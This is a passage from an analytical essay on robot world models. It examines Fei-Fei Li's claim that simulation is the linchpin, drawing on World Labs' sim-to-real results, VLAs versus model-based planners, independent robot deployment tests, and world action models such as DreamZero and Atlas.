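World Labs has since tried to close the sim-to-real gap for particular tasks. On 21 July, World Labs (2026) announced that the robotics company SceniX was joining it, but did not give a price. Li, Li and Casado (2026) discussed the purchase a week later in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*. The second Li is Yunzhu Li, a co-founder of SceniX and an assistant professor at Columbia University.

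On the same day, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented SceniX's real-to-sim-to-real method as a test of the essay's claim that the simulator is the linchpin. The team first records a real task, including the robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as a simulation. The real and simulated robots make the same fixed series of movements, and the team compares how the objects respond. The team then varies the lighting, clutter, camera position and physical properties thousands of times, trains a policy in these variations, and puts it on a real robot.

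Robots with policies trained this way worked for an hour without intervention on each of five tasks. They routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged a cable, moved test tubes, and picked single markers and single pencils out of a pile. The cord and the cable are the most impressive, because they bend while the robot handles them. The results address part of Li's complaint in June that robot demonstrations were short and narrow, although the strength of this evidence depends on how many times the robots completed each task in the hour.

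World Labs says the policies had zero real-world training data. That is accurate for the policies themselves, but real recordings and demonstrations went into building the simulations, so each new task still begins with work in the real world.

The team also checked whether simulation can predict which policy will do better on a real robot. A robot with two arms had to pass a cube from one to the other. The team ran every saved version of each policy through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half with the cube in positions like those in training and half with it elsewhere. Policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and they failed in similar places. But with only 50 real trials for each set of positions, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so these trials could not reliably rank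 two policies five points apart.

World Labs calls the combination of direct transfer and predictive testing a first. Predictive testing has a precedent in SIMPLER, a set of carefully built simulated environments from 2024. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that scores in SIMPLER correlated strongly with those of real robots. World Labs has a stronger claim to novelty in the range of robots and flexible objects to which its policies transferred.

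World Labs has also changed its standard for a simulator since June. In the essay, a simulator must respect Newton's laws. In July, World Labs wrote that a useful simulation need not match real success rates exactly, as long as it supports the same decisions, such as which of two policies to keep. Its system mixes representations and modelling techniques according to what matters for each task. This is sensible engineering and a much easier target, but it gives up on one faithful description that serves every purpose. For example, a simulation that models the power cord accurately may still be wrong about what it takes to tip over the refrigerator.

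By the looser standard, a simulator may not need explicit state. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* gives a correlation of 0.95 between eight policies' scores in the company's learned model and their scores on real robots. The model generates video from starting images alone. Runway found that the model outperformed PolaRiS, which rebuilds particular scenes with Gaussian splats after someone scans them and sets up the objects. Explicit state is still useful for training. World Labs' simulations can give a learning program the exact positions of objects, the forces between them and the results of actions the robot didn't take, while a program that trains on generated video has to estimate the positions and forces from the pictures.

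## Planners: deciding what a robot should do next

Planners, the third class in Li's essay on the World Labs website, turn an observation and a goal into an action. The policies that routed a power cord around a refrigerator for World Labs are planners. Li lists three kinds: vision-language-action models, model-based systems, and the newer world action models, which predict the future and the action together. The first two choose actions so differently that it is doubtful whether both should be called "world models".

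### Copying a demonstrator

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Developers usually start with a network that already connects pictures with text. People then operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and every command. For each recorded moment, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

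−log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here o is the camera image, ℓ is the instruction, a is the command the person gave, and π is the probability that the network assigns to that command. The quantity is zero if the network was certain of that command and grows as the probability falls.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes two influential examples. RT-2 learned from robot recordings and from images and text on the web. Its developers wrote the robot's actions as tokens, so the network could predict a movement the same way it predicts a word. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Tokens limit precision a little. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step and 256 tokens cover that range, each token covers about 0.4 millimetres. Some newer models have a separate module that outputs continuous numbers instead.

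A planner outputs a short list of numbers many times a second. In the *RoboColosseum* tests (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single research arm needs eight numbers, one for each of its seven joints and one for the gripper, and a two-armed robot needs 14. The model that Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes in *Helix* issues commands 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes its successor, which also takes in touch and the position of the robot's own body, and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

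The training formula doesn't depend on what the cup does after the push, so a VLA can learn to push well without predicting how far the cup will slide. It also gets little guidance about situations that no demonstrator encountered, such as a cup lying on its side after a clumsy grasp.

### Comparing three pushes

A model-based planner predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action with the best result. Suppose the cup stands 30 centimetres from the edge of the table, and the robot has to slide it to a point 5 centimetres from the edge, where someone can reach it. The friction coefficient is probably 0.4 but might be 0.3, and the planner gives these values probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. One cycle goes like this:

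1. The planner proposes three pushes, which would release the cup at 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second.
2. For each push and each friction value, the model predicts how far the cup will slide.
3. The planner scores each outcome. The score is minus the distance in centimetres between the cup and the target, or −100 if the cup falls.
4. It averages the scores according to the probabilities, and the robot makes the push with the highest average.

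| Release speed | Slide if friction is 0.4 | Score | Slide if friction is 0.3 | Score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 12.8 cm | −12.2 | 17.0 cm | −8.0 | −11.4 |
| 1.4 m/s | 25.0 cm | 0 | 33.3 cm (falls) | −100 | −20 |
| 1.6 m/s | 32.7 cm (falls) | −100 | 43.5 cm (falls) | −100 | −100 |

The middle push would be perfect on the more likely table, but the gentle one has the best average because it never sends the cup over the edge. The gentle push also reveals the friction, because if the camera shows that the cup slid 12.8 centimetres, the planner can rule out a friction coefficient of 0.3. It can then start a second cycle, where a release speed of 0.98 metres per second would carry the cup the remaining distance.

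Real planners may compare thousands of candidates, each a series of actions, and often carry out only the first action before planning again. This method, called model predictive control, can be slow. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan one action, and Helix would issue 3,200 commands in that time. But a model-based planner can take on a new goal as soon as someone changes the score. If the person moves to the other side of the table, the same predictions still apply, whereas a VLA needs to have learned from demonstrations of that task or a similar one.

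### Is a planner a world model?

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long separated the model, which predicts what an action will do, from the policy, which selects the action. Richard Sutton's Dyna kept them as two parts of one program. In this usage, a planner uses a world model, and a policy that never predicts anything doesn't have one. Li's class of planners includes VLAs, so at least some of its members would have no world model in this sense.

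*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by a Shanghai team, proposes reserving the term "world model" for systems that represent a state internally, model how it changes, and generate testable predictions. In the paper's restatement of Li's three classes, a planner "evaluates counterfactual futures" before choosing an action. The robot comparing three pushes does this but a plain VLA does not, so the paper's planner class is narrower than Li's, though the paper seems only to rephrase hers.

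Li's other writing gives the objection some support. In November 2025, she wrote that a world model must output the next state when given an action. In the July policy brief, she, Zhang and colleagues describe a planner as both choosing an action and predicting its effect. A VLA that outputs only commands meets neither description.

Li can reply that her definition is functional and that all three functions rest on the same knowledge. A network that chose the right push for many cups, tables and targets would have to base its choices on what each push would do, even if it never output a prediction. Someone could set targets 5, 10 and 15 centimetres from the table's edge and record the speed the network chose for each. Enough of these records would amount to a model of how cups slide.

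This reply works for a policy that succeeds at a wide range of goals, but it is much weaker for one that has learned a single task in one room, because its few choices reveal very little and it could have memorised them. The dispute over VLAs therefore depends partly on how general they are, which researchers can measure.

Both usages have drawbacks. Under Li's, a customer who hears "world model" cannot tell whether the product can predict what would happen if someone did something else. The difference also matters when engineers investigate an accident. If a model-based robot knocks a cup off the table, an engineer can compare the predicted slide with the real one and discover that the friction value was wrong, but a VLA may not have made a prediction to compare.

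Under the narrower usage, classifying a system requires looking inside it, and two robots that behave identically could get different labels. Dreamer is hard to classify because it simulates possible futures during training but does not have to when it acts.

The narrower usage of "world model" seems better, and "planner" works well as the name of a job. Li would lose little by accepting this, because her case for simulators depends on planners benefiting from predicted consequences, not on planners being world models.

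### A thermostat, a reflex and a chess engine

Three familiar examples show how far apart the two usages are.

A basic thermostat takes an observation (18 degrees) and a goal (20 degrees) and outputs an action (heating on). Li's definition, read literally, makes it a planner and therefore a world model. She could exclude it by saying she means robots in an "unstructured world", but that condition concerns the difficulty of the job, not the output. The Shanghai team's test excludes the thermostat because it predicts nothing. A thermostat that had learned that the house warms by two degrees an hour, and so turned on the heating at five to have the bedroom warm by six, would pass, though only minimally.

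A memorised driving reflex is closer to a VLA. Many drivers brake when they see brake lights ahead, without working out a stopping distance. The reflex counts as a planner because it turns an observation into an action, but it predicts nothing. On ice, a driver relying on it brakes as hard as usual and skids, while one who foresees the skid brakes earlier and more gently. But a VLA trained on plenty of icy roads might brake gently too. To find out whether it predicts the skid, researchers would have to test it on a surface missing from its training data or search its activations for the prediction.

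A conventional chess engine contains an exact world model, because the rules determine the position after every move. The engine tries out moves and replies on an internal board, scores the resulting positions, and picks a move. Under Li's criterion, the whole engine is a planner. Under the stricter usage, the world model is only the part that stores the board and applies the rules, and the search uses that part. Unlike a kitchen robot, the engine has complete information about the current state and a model that is never wrong.

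Li's criterion gives all three the same label, although only the chess engine can provide a record of the consequences it compared.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Li gives no count to support her claim that almost all recent robot demonstrations took place in constrained laboratories. She also claims that nobody had validated any of them "at the complexity, variability, or duration that real-world deployment demands". In July, Li, Zhang and colleagues changed "almost all" to "most" and left out the claim about validation. They also added that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably "within bounded domains".

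After the essay appeared, Nguyen and colleagues ran the largest independent test of general-purpose robot policies. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they carried out 5,699 paired trials at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using the objects there, and two systems attempted it in turn from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator did not know which system was which. *RoboArena* (2025) had used a similar blinded method in more than 600 paired trials of seven policies.

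Five of the eight systems were VLAs, and none of the eight had been trained on the task it was given. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7 per cent on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4 per cent on the hardest.

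The other three systems were general AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In 901 direct comparisons with VLAs, the general models got further with the task 394 times, got less far 265 times and tied the rest. The VLAs had no clear lead despite years of specialised robot training.

Some of the researchers had also helped build MolmoAct2, which did best of the five VLAs in every category. Their involvement is a reason for caution about the ranking, though the blinding reduces the risk of bias. The main finding is hardly affected, since even MolmoAct2 completed only 6 to 13 per cent of tasks.

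Practice made a large difference. In a separate set of trials, Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test, and then ran 25 trials. The model π0.5 succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time on five tasks with a two-armed robot. It succeeded 84 per cent of the time on five tasks with a single research arm, although it had ranked last of the five VLAs on that arm without practice. But on a walking humanoid, every policy failed every trial of all five tasks, which included hanging up keys and folding a towel.

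These results support Li's warning about demonstrations. A company could film the two-armed robot clearing a table all day and show almost no failures, but viewers would learn very little about how the same robot would do in a stranger's house. *RoboChallenge* (2025) found another limit a year earlier. π0.5 averaged 43.7 per cent when each task had its own tuned copy, but only 17.7 per cent when one copy handled every task. Results varied widely even among the separately tuned copies. The one for placing shoes on a rack succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, while the one for making a vegetarian sandwich never finished.

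Figure has reported a much better result in unfamiliar homes, from its own test. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested whether humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model could tidy toys, make beds and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had no data from these homes and got no partial credit. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single human safety intervention counted as a failure. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reported that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56 per cent. A version that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

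The homes and objects were new to the model, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore measured how well known skills carry over to new places, which is narrower than the improvised tasks in *RoboColosseum*. It is still the best evidence against the idea that robot learning works only in a laboratory. Salvador (2026) concluded in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that robots were still well short of doing household work dependably. If the three chores were equally hard and success at one did not affect the others, a robot with the success rate in Figure's test would complete all three in about 18 per cent of visits.

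### Full shifts in warehouses, factories and shops

Deployed robots do better because their owners choose the task and the place. In February 2026, the start-up Physical Intelligence described its π0.6 model packing real orders at a customer's site, where robots made by its partner Ultra ran for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". If that figure is a share of working time, people would have helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

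Li's claim that nobody had validated any demonstration was therefore too strong in one respect. A robot with a learned policy had already worked a whole shift with a known level of human help, though it did only one kind of work and the companies reported the result themselves.

Warehouses use robots on an even larger scale, though for a narrower job. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). These figures do not measure how often people had to step in, but customers would be unlikely to keep using the robots on that scale if they failed as often as the general-purpose policies in *RoboColosseum*. Li wrote that the gap between a demonstration and a reliable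 robot "remains vast" in a kitchen, a warehouse or an operating room, but it is no longer vast for unloading boxes in a warehouse.

Physical Intelligence's customers have since taken its models into other industries. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, as part of a commercial job. It doesn't report operating hours or intervention rates. Partners improve their robots by collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Repeating this process for every job works commercially, but it is far from a planner that can work in any kitchen.

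There is less evidence on humanoids. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store that was open for business (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026). According to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026), the robots handled 1,730 tasks between them, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and one could not manage stocking shelves. Neely also describes two Xiaomi humanoids that sorted parts in a factory for eight hours without a reported malfunction. Xiaomi would not say how many parts they sorted, so the shift showed endurance but not productivity.

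Few companies pay for such work so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in humanoids, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. It also quotes an industry founder's estimate that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and at most a few thousand of them were doing work. Most larger orders are still plans. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

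### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most serious counterexample to Li's second claim. They meet her definition of a planner because they turn observations and a goal, such as a passenger's destination, into actions. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars drive every day among people whose behavior isn't scripted, which is much closer to the "complexity, variability, or duration" she asked for than any laboratory demonstration.

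Li could answer that her sentence was about demonstrations in robot learning, not about cars. The July brief handles this better by treating cars as reliable within a bounded domain. A driverless taxi company decides in advance which streets to map, what weather its cars may drive in, and when they should pull over. Within those limits, engineers can collect evidence for years about one kind of job. A household robot has no comparable limits, because each home has its own layout and its owner may ask for something new every day.

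Driving and handling objects also differ physically. A car's planner has to control little more than steering, acceleration and braking, and a safe trip normally involves no contact with anything except the road. A two-armed robot's planner has to output 14 numbers at every step. The robot also has to touch the cup, gripping it hard enough to lift it without breaking it, and a camera cannot directly measure that force. A good driving record is therefore weak evidence that a planner will work in a kitchen, although it does show that a planner can work reliably among strangers when its makers limit where it operates.

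## Must simulation come first, or can one model learn all three functions?

Li ranks simulators first because she thinks the other two functions depend on them. Her reasoning takes up two short paragraphs of the essay on the World Labs website, and it has four steps:

1. Language is an abstraction of the world and pixels are a projection of it, but "geometry, physics, and dynamics are the world itself".
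2. From that level, one can derive both how things look and what an action will lead to.
3. A model that has mastered only rendering or only planning can derive neither of the other functions.
4. Simulation is therefore the linchpin.

Li also claims that all three functions draw on largely the same knowledge and are already merging. A laboratory should get simulation right first if the other functions derive from it, but if the knowledge is shared, the laboratory can start with rendering, because it has the most training data.

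### From a complete description to pictures and actions

The first premise holds only if "physics" is read broadly. Two cups with the same shape, weight and friction slide identically even if one is red and the other blue, but to draw them a program also needs their colour, the gloss of the glaze and the position of every lamp in the room. These are physical facts too, and Li can include them because her definition of state covers "every property". However, a physics engine doesn't need most of them and usually leaves them out.

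No simulator contains "the world itself" either. A mesh with a friction coefficient omits nearly everything about a cup, including the hairline crack in its handle. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* builds this limit into its definition of a world model, because nobody has the computing power to reproduce physical processes in full. Someone always has to decide what to leave out, and a choice that works well for drawing the cup may work badly for simulating what happens when it is dropped.

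The second premise holds for appearance, since graphics engines routinely derive pictures from descriptions. On actions, Li moves from "action consequences" in one paragraph to "action predictions for embodied agents" in the next, and if the second phrase means choosing what to do, it takes more than a simulator. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can simulate the game perfectly, but most of these people play it badly. A robot arm used in research needs eight numbers for each command. Even ten settings per number give 100 million possible commands and 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of ten commands. A perfect simulator could score any one of these sequences, but no computer could try them all.

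A planner therefore also needs a goal and a way to judge which actions are worth trying. It can learn to judge actions by practising in a simulator, as the robots that World Labs trained to route a power cord did. So "derivable in principle" still holds, at least with a full enough description and unlimited computing time.

A system may not learn best in that order, however. Li gives catching a set of keys as an example of spatial intelligence. Children learn to catch years before they learn any physics, and an adult who catches the keys can't report their speed. The brain may well compute something equivalent, but it doesn't need to be given a readable description first.

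The scarcity of labelled 3D data is another argument against putting simulation first, because a laboratory would be starting where it has the least data to learn from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by a team in Shanghai, proposes training first on filtered and annotated web video and last on a small set of robot recordings. It argues that the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise, and that only the internet is diverse enough. This is a premise of the paper rather than a finding, but it leads the paper to draw the opposite conclusion to Li's from the data shortage she describes.

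### What a perfect renderer would have to know

Whether the third premise is true depends on which actions a renderer has to respond to.

Suppose a renderer gives the correct probability of every series of future camera images, for any series of actions a robot might take. A planner could use it directly:

expected score of a₁ … a_H = Σ p(o₁ … o_H | h, a₁ … a_H) × score(o₁ … o_H)

Here h is what the robot has seen and done so far, a₁ to a_H are the next H actions, and the sum runs over all the image sequences that might follow. The score could be how close the cup ends up to a target. The formula contains no state, so as long as success is visible in the images, this renderer supplies the consequences of actions without outputting a state, and Li's premise does not hold for it.

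Now suppose the renderer responds only to camera movements, and the scene contains a stoneware cup and a steel cup with the same shape and glaze. The cups look identical from every side, so the renderer can be perfect without any information about which is which. But the stoneware cup weighs about 240 grams and the steel one about 780. If both have a friction coefficient of 0.4, a push of 2 newtons slides the stoneware cup but not the steel one. Li's premise is true of this renderer, because no number of viewpoints reveals the weight.

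Real interactive renderers fall between these two cases. Representing weight can help a model trained on thousands of pushes, but it would barely help one trained only on camera movements, even though both output frames. The type of output, which Li sorts by, is therefore a poor guide to what a model had to learn.

Her argument is stronger for planners. A robot policy can pick up cups well without any information about the wallpaper, so there is no reason to expect it to be able to draw the room.

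### Two claims that pull apart

The essay contradicts itself at one point. At the end of her account of the three functions, Li writes that a model that can draw a cup from every side should also, in principle, be able to simulate a push. Five paragraphs later, she writes that a model that has mastered only rendering can't do this. The example of the stoneware and steel cups counts against the first statement. Li later makes a safer claim about a model that "truly understands" the cup, including its response to force, but such a model could simulate a push almost by definition.

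Li's two claims are consistent if "simulation" means a kind of knowledge rather than a kind of system. On this reading, simulation is the knowledge of how things respond to force, which any good renderer or planner has to learn. But then the ranking is no longer a reason to build a system that outputs geometry, since a network might learn the same things from video and store them in a form nobody can read. Li seems to want the ranking to support building such a system too. She defines a simulator by an output that people and programs can compute on, and she presents Marble as her company's first step towards one.

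A month later, Li co-authored a Stanford policy brief whose position is closer to the weaker version. In the July brief, Zhang and colleagues say that explicit simulation may matter a great deal for getting the physics right, but that "it is not the only" way to do so. They point to recent unified models that learn rendering, dynamics and control together, in which planning emerges "directly from learned visual dynamics rather than from an intermediate simulator". The brief's section on the three functions does not repeat the claim that simulators matter most. The statement that simulation is not the only way is a plain exception to the linchpin argument, although the brief has nine authors and Li may not have written that sentence herself.

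The brief's sentence also conflates planning well with simulating accurately. A robot may choose good actions even if its predictions are wrong in ways that don't matter for the task. One of the brief's examples of simulation is testing whether a bridge can bear a military convoy. An engineer doing that needs numerical values for loads and stresses, which a model that has learned to fold towels from video doesn't provide. Models of the kind the brief describes can show that robots can plan without a separate simulator, but they can't show that engineers can do without one.

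### How a video model becomes a robot controller

Those unified models are the world action models, the newest of Li's three kinds of planner. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains how they differ from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn about physics only by learning to copy robot commands. A world action model starts from a video generator, which has learned how scenes change but not how to follow instructions.

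Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one of the best-known examples at NVIDIA. Their model, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters. The conversion works like this:

1. The team starts with a model that turns a still image into a video, already trained on a huge amount of footage from the web.
2. They add small modules that read the robot's joint positions and commands, and one that outputs commands. If the robot has several cameras, the team joins their pictures into a single frame, so the video network itself needs no redesign.
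3. They cut robot recordings into short chunks and add the same level of noise to the frames and the commands in a chunk. The network receives the clean earlier frames, the instruction and the joint positions, and learns to recover both the frames and the commands.
4. In use, the network generates the next chunk of video together with matching commands. The robot carries out the commands, and the system then replaces the imagined frames in its memory with what the cameras recorded.

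The last step prevents the build-up of errors that troubles interactive renderers, because each prediction starts from real images.

Ye and colleagues describe what the network learns as a product of two probabilities:

p(frames, commands | past, instruction, joints) = p(frames | past, instruction, joints) × p(commands | past, frames, joints)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction. The second, called inverse dynamics, is the probability of the commands given the frames they lead to. If the predicted frames show the hand moving ten centimetres to the left, few commands would produce them. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first factor, which the video model has already partly learned.

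Leaving the instruction out of the second factor assumes that the frames show everything the instruction asked for. That is reasonable for "move the cup to the left" but less so for "hold the cup gently", since a gentle grip and a firm one can look the same on camera.

DreamZero learns both factors in one network because separate modules can produce video and commands that don't match. Suppose a bottle is in the way and the hand could go round either side with equal probability. If one module generated the video and another independently generated the commands, the two outputs would have the hand going round different sides half the time.

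Generating video is also slow. The robot would have waited more than five seconds for each chunk of commands, but Ye and colleagues made the system 38 times faster, so it produces about seven chunks a second.

### DreamZero's results and the case against them

The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of robot recordings, a small amount for the field, and compared it with leading VLAs on real robots. On tasks and in places that were new to the models, its average task progress was more than twice theirs. Progress includes credit for partly finished tasks, so DreamZero did not necessarily complete twice as many. After further training on particular tasks, it still led by 10 per cent in new surroundings.

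Ye and colleagues explain the difference with two examples. A VLA can carry a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift because its training data includes web images of her face and robot recordings of carrying things. But it fails to untie a shoelace if none of the robot recordings showed that skill. A video model may have been trained on many clips of people untying shoelaces.

Two further experiments tested how much video alone can help. In the first, the team showed DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing tasks, or 20 minutes of a different robot, YAM, with no record of the commands. Its progress on unseen tasks rose by more than 42 per cent in relative terms, so a score of 30 would have become about 43. In the second, a model trained on the AgiBot G1 robot learned to control YAM from half an hour of unstructured recordings.

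The most important finding for Li's argument is that larger video models made better predictions, which led to better actions. In this case, a better renderer produced a better planner without an explicit simulator.

Other researchers have found a smaller advantage or none. *OpenWAM* (2026) compared the two families across several benchmarks and found no substantial overall gap. World action models did better in situations like those in their training data, and VLAs did better outside them, which is the reverse of DreamZero's result. It also found that enough varied training data could make up for either weakness. That might explain part of the conflict, since Ye and colleagues deliberately collected varied recordings instead of many repetitions of the same task. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about such comparisons, which usually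 involve systems that different teams built separately and that differ in much more than whether they predict video.

Results on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, show where the models go wrong. It changes one aspect of a familiar task at a time. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects success rates for three VLAs and one world action model, LingBot-VA:

| What changes | π0 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | π0.5 (VLA) | LingBot-VA (world action model) |
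|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 81.4% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 53.1% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 23.4% | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 75.7% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.2% | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Objects | 68.9% | 71.8% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.0% | 89.7% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Sensor noise | 79.0% | 62.7% | 89.7% | 64.4% |
| Overall | 53.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 69.5% |

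Three of the four models, including LingBot-VA, scored lowest when the camera was moved. These tests change the viewpoint but leave the cup in place, so a robot that worked from accurate 3D coordinates should hardly be affected. Video training evidently hadn't given LingBot-VA a stable representation of the layout. An earlier comparison cited in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* also found that world action models were vulnerable to geometric changes, and that they were slower. This is good evidence for the geometric part of Li's argument.

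But π0.5, which isn't a simulator either, did much better than the other three from new positions, and the table doesn't show that explicit geometry is the only solution. *GeoSem-WAM* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, adding geometric information to a world action model only during training. The finished controller therefore doesn't have to output geometry that people could inspect.

### Practising prediction and then leaving it out

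Li describes joint prediction as letting a model "imagine what will happen and what to do", though the imagining may be optional once the model is trained. Another system, Fast-WAM, learned to predict future frames during training, but its developers found that it didn't need to generate them while controlling the robot. *AR-WAM* (2026) summarises their result as showing that prediction matters as a training signal, and *GeoSem-WAM* reports the same conclusion.

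Predicting frames during training makes the network learn how things move, and it can then go straight from an image to a command. The robot would then benefit from the knowledge Li calls simulation without running a simulation when it acts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) fits this account. It found that world action models often had more internal features related to the future than VLAs did, and disturbed irrelevant objects less. The study used simulated benchmarks and could show only a correlation between these features and less disturbance.

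Short tasks may make this shortcut look better than it is. The robot that had to choose between three pushes avoided knocking the cup off the table because it compared what each would do. A controller that skips the comparison must already have learned the cautious push. For longer tasks, *ZimaBlue* (2026) objects that many joint models tie the video and the commands to the same short period. Correcting a grip takes a fraction of a second and clearing a table takes minutes, so they need forecasts of different lengths.

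Keeping the simulator separate could also make the system easier to engineer. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey that mostly favours joint models, acknowledges that developers can design, test and replace the parts of a modular system one at a time, and can inspect what passes between them. The survey also points out that a good predictive model is not enough to control a robot. Similarly, knowing the rules of chess is not enough to play it well.

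The experiments so far count against Li's claim that planners need simulators in her sense, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that planners benefit from learning how things move. None of them tests whether a planner trained in an excellent explicit simulator would do even better on the same budget. That comparison would bear most directly on her ranking.

### Cosmos 3 and what counts as one model

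*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* credits NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 with all three functions, depending on its mode, which on paper makes it the closest to the unified model that Li predicts. But switching between functions would not by itself confirm her second claim, because three unrelated networks behind one interface could also do that. If the functions rest on the same knowledge, training a model on one of them should make it better at another. DreamZero's link between video quality and robot performance is evidence of this kind. So is the result reported for WorldVLA, which combines a VLA with a world model. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, WorldVLA's developers report that each half improves the other.

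The label "simulate" also needs checking, because the Shanghai team defines a simulator so broadly that a model can cover all three categories without producing anything an architect can measure.

### Atlas learns pictures and depth together

World Labs released its own attempt at a more general model on 1 September 2026. In a TWIML AI podcast episode released the same day, *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), Johnson, a co-founder of the company, explained why the field still has no established method for building such systems.

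World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The network processes a sequence one element at a time, as a language model does, but an element can be a whole image or a depth map, which records the distance at each pixel. It produces each new image or depth map by removing noise. Every image or depth map comes with a camera pose, which gives the network the viewpoint.

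Depth and pose are enough to place a pixel in space. If a pixel lies u columns to the right of the centre of the image, the camera's focal length is f pixels, and the depth is d, the point is u × d / f to the right of the camera's axis. For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the depth is 2 metres, a pixel 500 columns to the right of the centre corresponds to a point 1 metre to the right of the axis. Doing this for every pixel in every view gives a cloud of points, which Atlas can fill in and convert to Gaussian splats.

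Atlas invents whatever it has not been shown. In one example, World Labs gave it a ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas got the garden right but made up the buildings around it. With a second photograph, it also got the cottage next to the garden right, and with a third, the main house.

In the first of World Labs' two tests, outside raters judged which of two videos better followed a planned camera movement. They preferred Atlas to each of five video models between 75 and 94 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Atlas, because it received the path as coordinates while the other models received a description in words. The company acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them.

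The second test is more informative. It compared Atlas with open-source models built only to estimate the 3D position of each pixel from a few photographs. Atlas's average error was about 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the best of those models, and it had the lowest error on six of seven datasets. At a distance of four metres, 2.5 per cent is roughly ten centimetres. On the street scenes of the KITTI dataset, the error was 6 per cent. These results are impressive for a general model, but an architect would still need to take measurements by hand.

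This result supports Li's second claim for two of the three functions, since a network trained to both draw and measure scenes beat specialists at measuring. But it doesn't support the linchpin argument. In Li's account, appearance derives from geometry, yet a World Labs co-founder posting as jcjohns on Hacker News said that many of the published Atlas results are frames generated "without any explicit underlying 3D representation" (johnsutor, 2026). Explicit 3D is an optional output. Li's company improved its geometry by training one model on pictures and depth together, without first building a simulator to derive the pictures from.

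### Which of the three functions Atlas performs

Atlas is a renderer that can also recover shape. It is not a planner, and it does only part of a simulator's job.

According to the launch post, Atlas "serves as a world simulator", but in the Hacker News thread the co-founder placed it "somewhere between renderer and simulator". He said it doesn't predict actions to drive a robot, though it can help train another model that does. He also defined a simulator more strictly than Li does, as a system that predicts how the world responds to actions. By that definition, depth maps don't count as simulation.

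The only action Atlas takes as input is a camera movement, which changes the view but not the world. It is therefore like the renderer that can't tell the steel cup from the stoneware one. It can show some movement, such as cars in a street, and the co-founder named this as an area to improve. Camera movement covers much of what a robot needs if it only has to find its way around. From 24 frames of a phone video, Atlas can reconstruct a large space and then generate what a robot's cameras and depth sensors would record along a route. For robots that handle objects, World Labs writes only that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation.

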